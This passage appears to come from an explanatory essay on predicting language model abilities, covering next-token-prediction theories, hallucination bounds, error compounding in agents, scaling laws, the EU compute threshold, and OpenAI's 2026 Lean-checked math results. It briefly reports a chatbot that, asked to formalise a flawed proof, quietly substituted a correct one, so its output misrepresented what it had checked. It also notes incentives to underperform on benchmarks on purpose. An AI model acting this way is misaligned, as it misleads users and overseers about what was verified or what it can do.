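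Some of these results are stronger evidence about the training objective than others. Almost anything that learns from examples does better on what it has practised, so the gap between common and rare tasks is weak evidence that next-word prediction specifically causes it. The effect of the answer's probability is better evidence, because a text predictor would be expected to favour ordinary sentences and a codebreaking program would not.

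The predictions also depend on data that outsiders can't see. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues counted, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that OpenAI's training data may contain a different mix of documents. That is possible, but it means the theory predicts the broad pattern better than the ranking of individual shifts.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that one task is harder for a model than another, never that the model can't do the harder one. They could therefore use simple prompts. A better prompt might raise both scores, but the theory would still hold as long as the gap remained wherever the model still made errors. Because the claim is only comparative, the theory can't be used to predict whether a given model will score 90% or 9%.

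They also point to independent work from the same year by Wu and colleagues, who changed the rules of familiar tasks. Models did worse, for instance, when they had to assume that Python numbers list positions from one instead of zero.

OpenAI's o1 was a natural next test because its developers had trained it to reason as well as to predict text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 scored about equally on the common and rare versions of the original tasks. This could mean that o1 was no longer sensitive to how common a task is, or that the tasks were too easy to reveal that sensitivity, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. On ciphers with improbable answers, it did better with the common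 shift of 13 than with the rarer shift of 12.

The probability of the answer still had a large effect on o1's decoding accuracy, which ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The amount of reasoning also varied, even when scores were nearly equal. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second letters.

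McCoy and colleagues attribute this pattern to both kinds of training. Their explanation is plausible, but because it fits both the improvement and the remaining weakness, it should also predict how much of each to expect, and it doesn't. The tests also cover models from 2023 and 2024. The theory gives a reason to look for the same pattern in a newer model, but only a new test can show how large it is.

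### Why models state falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a minimum rate of error from the training objective. Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Their proof treats a base model as a set of probabilities over plausible statements, some valid and the rest errors, and it assumes that every statement in the training text is valid. The central idea is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements come from real text and half are errors picked at random. We can make the model take the quiz by counting a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where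 |E| is the number of possible errors. Each kind of quiz mistake then goes with errors in the model's own writing:

1. The model accepts an error. It must then produce that error with a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, so the model writes these errors at more than twice the rate at which they count as quiz mistakes.
2. The model rejects valid statements. Suppose that these make up 10% of real text, and so 5% of the quiz. A model whose probabilities match real text overall must give about 10% of its total probability to low-scoring statements. But each rejected valid statement gets at most 1/|E|, and if errors greatly outnumber valid statements, the valid ones account for very little of that 10%. Errors take up the rest.

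Either way, the rate of error in writing is about double the rate of error in the quiz. The exact result is

err ≥ 2 · err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the model and real text in the total probability of the statements that score above the threshold. Training on text tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

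Some facts are impossible to recognise without having seen them. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, for example, and 364 of the possible dates are wrong. To estimate how often such facts come up, Kalai and colleagues use an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of examples that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next example will be new.

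Suppose a tiny corpus mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two obscure people once each. Two of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once, so there is roughly a 20% chance that the next birthday belongs to someone the corpus never mentions. The model can only guess that date, and it will nearly always guess wrong. A base model trained on data with this pattern should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

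Ten mentions are far too few for the theorem to guarantee a minimum error rate, because it subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from the bound, where N is the number of training examples. It also subtracts 2/364 for the chance of a lucky guess and δ for miscalibration. If 20% of examples occur once and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 7.7% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million.

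The bound constrains only a calibrated model. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, which is consistent with the theorem because such a model doesn't match its training text. If the text gives a date in 90% of cases and the model never does, δ is 0.9 and the bound drops below zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their simple counterexample is a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says that it doesn't know.

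"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that finished products still invent facts such as birthdays because benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines mark answers as simply right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". On these, a model that is 40% sure of its answers would average 0.4 points per question by guessing and none by abstaining. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would average 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, and abstaining would be better. The paper proposes that benchmarks state such penalties in the prompt.

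This second argument is weaker than the theorem. It shows that guessing is the best policy for a test-taker who wants marks, but not that pressure from benchmarks made any particular model guess. Researchers could test the effect of the two scoring rules by training two copies of a model, one under each rule, and seeing whether one abstains more.

### Whether a simple objective implies a simple system

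Many critics draw a much broader conclusion from the training objective, that a language model is "just a next-token predictor" and so cannot reason, calculate or understand. Their argument has some force, because prediction training changes the weights only to make the next token in a document more probable. It doesn't check whether statements are true or inferences valid, so a model may learn what a correct calculation looks like without learning to calculate. A model that decodes shift ciphers with shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2 seems to be an example.

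Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, answer that by the same logic humans are "just next-child producers". Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, yet it produced brains that can do algebra. A simple objective need not produce a simple system, because doing well at it may require complicated means. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds the example of a monk who takes a vow of celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for reproduction. We can't infer what a brain is doing when it does a sum or takes a vow from the process that built it.

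Hussain and colleagues grant that the analogy between evolution and text prediction is imperfect. Human ancestors may have lived in a richer environment than a collection of online text, and evolution involved pressures, such as competition for resources, that have no obvious counterpart in text prediction. These differences don't undermine the analogy's purpose, which is to show that a simple objective need not produce a simple system, but the analogy can't show that any model reasons.

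The best prediction of what follows "62 × 79 =" is 4898. There are too many possible products to memorise, so weights that carry out multiplication would predict such text better than weights that store examples. The training objective therefore favours learning to multiply, but only slightly, because products of large numbers are a tiny part of all text and errors on them add little to the training loss. We cannot tell whether a model can multiply just from knowing that it was trained to predict text.

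The premise that a model has learned only from predicting tokens is also often out of date. Hussain and colleagues point out that developers now train most models further with reinforcement learning, including on tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer, though most of the data and computation still goes into prediction. A critic could therefore argue that the later training matters little. People can test that claim, and the o1 results suggest a mixed answer. The gap in performance between common and rare tasks mostly closed, but the probability of the answer still had a large effect.

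Kalai and colleagues give another reason not to put much weight on next-token prediction. Their bound applies to any system that fits a distribution of text, whether or not it writes one word at a time, and they remark that human speakers also produce one word at a time. Hussain and colleagues exempt the work of McCoy and colleagues from their criticism. An argument that identifies the tasks on which a model should do worse can turn out to be wrong, whereas saying that a model "just" predicts the next token doesn't identify any such tasks.

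### Whether errors compound

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has a more precise argument against writing one token at a time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, states it as follows. If every token has an independent chance e of containing an error that the model can't recover from, then the chance that an answer of n tokens is entirely correct is

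(1 − e)^n

If the per-token error rate e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. For 1,000 tokens, the probability is about 1 in 23,000. Better training that cuts e to 0.1% only delays the decline, and the probability still falls to about 0.37 at 1,000 tokens.

Miranda accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems meet its two assumptions. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), which discusses a 2024 interview with LeCun, reports that LeCun himself has called the first assumption, independence, a strong one.

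Suppose a model never errs on half the questions people ask it and has a 2% chance of error per token on the other half. Its average error rate is 1% per token, as before. But it gets 57% of 100-token answers right instead of 37%, and half of 1,000-token answers right, where the formula predicts almost none. The errors are concentrated in the hard questions, so they are not independent. An average error rate per token is therefore a poor guide to how often long answers will be right.

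The second assumption, that errors are permanent, matters even more. A model can't delete a token it has written, but it can write that the last line was wrong and redo it. If it has a 1% chance per token of going off track, and a 10% chance per token of getting back on, then in the long run it is on track about 91% of the time (10/11), however long the answer is. Some errors are permanent, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file, but a model can usually correct an addition slip in a chain of thought.

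The arithmetic tests described earlier also count against the formula, because models did better when they wrote thousands of tokens. To be right even half the time after 5,000 tokens, a model that never corrected itself would need an error rate below about 1 in 7,200 per token. Writing out steps does lower e, as LeCun's defenders can reply, but then e changes with the length of the answer, and raising 1 − e to a higher power is no longer a valid way to extrapolate from a short answer to a long one.

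The argument is more plausible for agents, systems in which a language model carries out a long task by taking many actions with tools. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used results from the research organisation METR on 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between seconds and hours to complete. He found that the results roughly fit a constant failure rate, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour should complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Ord suggests that this pattern arises because a long task consists of many subtasks, failing any of them fails the whole task, and agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

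Ord's model has the same form as LeCun's argument, but it does not attribute failures to how the agent produces text, and it measures length in human working time rather than tokens. Ord also estimated the failure rate from tests, whereas LeCun assumed that a fixed rate exists.

The fit was never exact. A constant rate of failure implies that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's own account of the method, reports that they are a quarter to a sixth as long. It also reports, based on failed runs, that newer models adapt to their mistakes much more than an earlier version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

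In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and s sets the time scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, at around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete about 20% of four-hour tasks, instead of the 6% that a constant rate implies. But it would do worse on short tasks, completing 84% of six-minute tasks instead of 93%.

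But a curve of this kind can't show that the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose that every task has a constant failure rate, but some tasks are harder per minute than others. As tasks get longer, agents fail nearly all the hard ones, so the remaining successes come mostly from the easy ones. The overall curve then flattens, just as it would if agents became more reliable as they worked through a task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's are compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

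Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. At a constant failure rate, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so an agent should succeed on both short runs as often as it succeeds on the long one. If the rate falls during a task, succeeding on both short runs should be rarer, because each run includes the risky early stage. For the five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao found that two successes were more common than a constant or falling rate would produce, which is the opposite of what Ord had concluded. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

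All of this assumes that separate runs are independent, that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, and that the time a task takes humans is a good measure of its difficulty. If human time measures difficulty only loosely, two runs of the same task will tend to succeed or fail together, which looks the same in the data as a rising failure rate. Zhao says that telling the two apart would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

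## The case for predicting ability from scale

Reasoning from the training objective can suggest which of two tasks a model will do worse on, but not whether it will score 90% or 9%. Proponents of scaling try to predict the score from three quantities known before training starts: the number of parameters (the adjustable weights), the number of tokens in the training data, and the compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so compute can be estimated from the other two.

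Predicting ability from scale is useful because the largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars and nobody can test a model before it exists. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) list engineers, economists and governments among those who want forecasts, and quote OpenAI's statement that much of the GPT-4 project went into making training "scale predictably". Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI used much smaller runs to forecast how the model would do on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

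### A formula for the loss

The best-established forecasts are of the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 100% gives a loss of zero.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

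L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict exactly how a text will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

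Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and re-estimated the constants. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. We can apply these to Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions, which had 70 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion training tokens:

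L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Doubling both the parameters and the data takes four times the compute. The last two terms fall to 0.0640 and 0.0583, which lowers the loss to about 1.940. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.4%, and under the formula it can never exceed 16.2%.

These constants replace a faulty set. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program stopped too early, and they also rounded the values they published. Their constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team used to train Chinchilla. Even without the rounding, the original constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.921, which differs from the corrected figure by more than quadrupling the compute would reduce the loss. Both sets of constants were fitted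 to models much smaller than Chinchilla, and small differences between fitted curves grow as the curves are extended.

The formula is also open to revision. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting method as still widely used, but *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a different formula that predicted the results of seven large runs substantially better. Those runs used 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the runs used for fitting. Forecasts of loss can span larger gaps in compute. In *Predict before you train* (2026), researchers predicted the loss of five models to within 1%, using runs with as little as a 113th of the compute, though these models learned from particle collisions rather than text.

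### Why abilities can seem to appear suddenly

Nobody can tell from a fall in loss from 1.974 to 1.940 whether the larger model can multiply, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and scores on particular tasks don't always improve as smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small models failed and large ones succeeded. They called abilities that appear only in larger models emergent, and concluded that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

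Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a tester gives a point only if all ten are right. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the model earns the point with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
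|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's accuracy on each step can rise steadily with scale while its accuracy on whole questions stays near zero and then shoots up. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. If each question takes ten independent steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it answers about 0.1% of questions correctly and has an 82% chance of scoring zero on a test of 200 questions.

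LeCun's argument about compounding errors uses the same formula, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that the independence assumption is false here too. They use it as an approximation and check its predictions. On four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, models in the GPT-3 family seemed to improve suddenly as they got larger when an answer earned a point only if every digit was right. When the researchers counted wrong tokens in the same answers, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In the BIG-Bench collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

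An answer with nine of its ten digits right is still no use to someone who needs the product of two numbers, so the jump in usefulness is real. But the reply implies that a tester who measures success on each step may be able to forecast a jump that whole-answer scores would hide. In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), the scores of 19 models stayed near zero up to a certain amount of training compute and then rose abruptly. The researchers fitted a trend to the weaker models, and it accurately predicted the stronger models' success at every intermediate step. It failed only at the last step, a simple division, which they suggest was because errors had accumulated by then.

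But scoring doesn't account for every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on two exam-style benchmarks began to rise only after the loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) poses a greater problem for predicting ability from scale. It compares models trained to add that differed only in their random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training). When the models were tested on longer sums than they had trained on, their results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous score. If models of the same size, trained on the same data, can end up with different abilities, scale can at best give the probability that a model will have a given ability.

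### How accurately scale predicts task scores

The most favourable results come from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict benchmark scores directly from compute. They use the formula

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the share of questions answered correctly, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale Q so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose that a model scores 50% and that ten times the compute halves −log Q. The score then rises to 71%, and another tenfold increase takes it to 84%.

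Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. Errors ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The error on one programming benchmark was 1.5 points, but this was 13% of the score because scores were so low.

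They got these results under favourable conditions. All the runs in this test used the same mix of data and 20 tokens per parameter, and the fit left out every run that scored less than five points above chance. The formula can therefore extend a rise that has already begun, but it can't predict when a model will first do better than guessing. The forecasts also don't reach very far. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 spanned a thousandfold increase in compute, but it predicted an average over programming problems, and OpenAI noted that success on individual problems could fall as models grew.

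Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined a wider set of 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend. Small changes to the experiment also affected the results. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one research group's models followed a clean trend, while those of another group, which used a different number of answer choices, did not.

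The tasks outside the 39% may still be predictable by other methods. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores fitted a straight-line relation to a transformed loss, so a regular S-shaped curve counted as a failure. They also found that one apparent lack of trend arose because the models' losses were too similar. Together with Apple's results, their finding suggests that scale forecasts are useful when the task is known, the training recipe is fixed and the increase in compute is modest, but that it isn't safe to assume a new task will follow the pattern.

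Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on how a model ranks the right answer against a few particular wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most tempting wrong answer 5%, and a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability but gets the question wrong. In their data, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions on one benchmark. The share fell to about 40% when they measured that probability relative to the listed alternatives, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Partial credit did not restore it, so the method that smoothed out the jumps in arithmetic scores doesn't work everywhere.

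Newer methods reduce the errors by using more test results. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future scores from its earlier ones and from its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. However, the network needs the model's earlier scores on a task to predict later ones.

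### A compute threshold in European law

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers of such models must assess and manage systemic risks, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

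Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations, or roughly a seventeenth of the threshold. With the same ratio of data to parameters, a model would reach the threshold at about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. The largest runs that Krajewski and colleagues predicted used about a 250th of the threshold, so the small errors in their predictions are weak evidence about models near it.

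The case for a compute threshold is that governments need a measure they can check early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers can estimate compute before they build a model, and that outsiders may be able to verify it by monitoring data centres. But the report recommends against using compute alone, partly because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

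A provider can contest the presumption. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, the burden of proof is on the provider. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, adds that the provider must base its argument on what the model can do. The presumption from scale therefore holds only until someone produces better evidence. However, the provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, when its evidence about the finished model would have to be a forecast because it cannot yet have tested that model.

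A model's abilities can also qualify it for designation when its training compute is below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biological model trained with about 10^24 operations, because it could contribute to biological risks.

The threshold also becomes outdated as the field advances, because the law compares a model with the most advanced models of the day, but 10^25 is a fixed number. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission, which can change the number or add benchmarks, had not committed to an update. One proposal, in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, would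 compare a model's weighted total score on several benchmarks with that of a reference model, with a review every six months. This would replace scale with tests, but it would also give companies a reason to do badly on purpose, a problem the proposal also discusses.

### A better model from less training compute

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, even though GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, and the estimate covers only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it.

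Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI divided its compute differently between the stages of training. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times more compute on pre-training (learning to predict text) than on post-training (all the training that follows). New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a $20 million pre-training run followed by $2 million of the new post-training can match the performance of a $200 million pre-training run. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark.

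This doesn't refute the loss formula, which describes what happens when a developer increases parameters and data and changes nothing else. GPT-4.5 may even have performed as well as expected for its scale. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, extrapolated from Meta's Llama 3 models and found GPT-4.5 on or above the trend, though the comparison is informal and spans two companies' models. Epoch AI itself expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

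The finding is a bigger problem for the legal threshold, which counts operations regardless of what the developer used them for. If a tenth of the compute can produce the same performance, total compute can't reliably rank models by ability. The total is also hard to define. Epoch AI asks whether the compute for a small model should include the compute for training a larger one that wrote some of its training data. Abilities can also change after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models became much better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the compute thresholds it reviews counts the computation a model uses while answering.

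### A regularity without an accepted mechanism

Researchers find the constants in a scaling law by training a series of models, measuring them and fitting a curve. They cannot derive the constants from the transformer's design or from the objective of predicting text. To forecast scores on a benchmark, they also need scores on that benchmark from smaller models or from earlier in the same training run, so a scaling law gives no forecast for a task that nobody has tested. This dependence on measurement makes a scaling law a very different kind of theory from a proof about what one forward pass can compute.

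The proposed "quantization model", which *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) discusses, would explain both the smooth loss and the sudden abilities. In this account, a model learns many separate skills, each of them abruptly, and the sum of these small jumps looks like a smooth curve. Similarly, a life insurer can forecast how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. If this is right, developers could forecast the loss very accurately and still not know whether the next model will be able to multiply.

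The model remains a hypothesis. Lourie and colleagues say that the field still needs a theory of why scaling is predictable in some cases and not in others. Without one, a developer's only reason to expect a curve to hold at a hundred times the compute is that it has held so far, and the developer has to test the new model to find out whether it did.

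## The case for relying on tests

Theorists need tests to find out whether their predictions are right, as do developers who forecast a model's scores from its scale. McCoy and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-4, and Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson compared theories of the transformer with experimental results. Defenders of testing conclude that a theory must be rejected if it implies that a model will fail and the model succeeds.

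The simplest argument for relying on tests rests on a single success. If a chatbot multiplies two twenty-digit numbers correctly in some set-up, then it can do so in that set-up at least sometimes, and any theory that rules this out is either false or about something else. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, think people rely on tests for too much, but they accept that a completed task conclusively shows that the ability is there, and so sets a lower bound on what the system can do.

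That is a little too strong, because even a random text generator will occasionally print the right product of two small numbers. But the product of two twenty-digit numbers has 39 or 40 digits, and no program will ever guess it by chance. A single success is therefore better evidence when there are more possible answers and when the model can't have seen the answer in training.

Users have their own reason to prefer tests. A company that buys a coding assistant needs programs that run, and it buys a whole system made up of the model, the tools and the harness. A test covers all of these working together, while a theorem about one forward pass covers only the model. Tests also work where no theory applies. For example, people can read fifty condolence letters written by a model and say which ones they would send.

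The position is much older than language models. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote sonnets because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that we can't verify the inner states of other people either. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, objects that we have much more evidence about other people's inner states than their conversation, since they share our kind of nervous system, body and childhood. This is a good objection to treating behaviour as proof of thought, but it has less force against a claim that a model can multiply, because we can check its answers without knowing how it reached them.

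Organisations that evaluate models today work largely as Turing proposed. METR, for instance, gives new models long software tasks and uses the results to judge whether they could automate AI research.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A machine-checked proof of an open problem is about the clearest single success that a test can yield. In most tests, a person has to judge whether the answer is right and can get it wrong. Writing the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, largely removes this problem. The theorem and the proof are both code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Nobody can produce a long proof by luck, and if the theorem was an open problem, the model is also unlikely to have copied the proof from a published source.

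On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most results followed a fixed procedure and took, on average, as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. If every family has one main result, about 156 have a formal proof and 216 do not.

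Human readers have to check the results that lack a formal proof, and they soon found mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* adds that OpenAI revised another fourteen. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some serious errors among the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean.

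Some of the claims are about famous problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximate solutions to certain problems, and a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had not confirmed either result at the time of the release, and the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

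A missing Lean proof is weak evidence of a mistake, because formalising a result can take far more work than proving it. According to Epoch AI, an 18-page proof by an earlier OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had formalised.

When Lean accepts a proof, people still have to check two things. The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal theorem, so someone has to read that theorem and confirm that it states the original problem, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. Someone also has to compare the code with the written paper, because the two can differ.

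*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes an exchange in which a user gave a chatbot a bad proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression is 1. The user asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean. The chatbot's code instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took this as a check of the written proof would have believed a wrong proof.

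Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One step in the paper bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs five. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

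This matters more to mathematicians, who want an argument they can learn from, than to someone asking what the system can do. One correct proof is enough for a capability claim, and the Lean code is one, provided that the system produced it. Lean can't confirm that, because the code would compile whoever had the idea. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier set of results, states that the mathematical arguments came from the model but that OpenAI staff helped to formalise the proofs. In the Navier–Stokes case, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it.

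The set-up behind the October release is also partly unknown. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. But according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company did not publish the prompts, and Sutherland would treat the claim as unverified until others can run the model and replicate the results. The formalised proofs refute the claim that no system built on a language model could prove an open theorem. They don't conflict with the circuit theorems, which limit a single forward pass. But they don't show what would happen if another mathematician gave the model her own problem.

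The release also does not include a success rate. The number of families, 372, is about 9% of the 4,000 problems, but this is not a success rate because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, and a family need not correspond to one problem. Sutherland has asked the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands.

Outsiders cannot examine a claimed success unless the proof is published. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem, but it kept the 1,147-page proof secret while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

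### From a score to an estimate

To learn how often a model succeeds, a tester needs many tasks drawn from a definite set. Suppose an accounting firm has 50,000 invoices from last year. It draws 200 at random, asks a model to find the amount due on each, and gets 170 correct answers, or 85%. The model's success rate on all 50,000 is probably near 85%, and statisticians can calculate how near it is likely to be.

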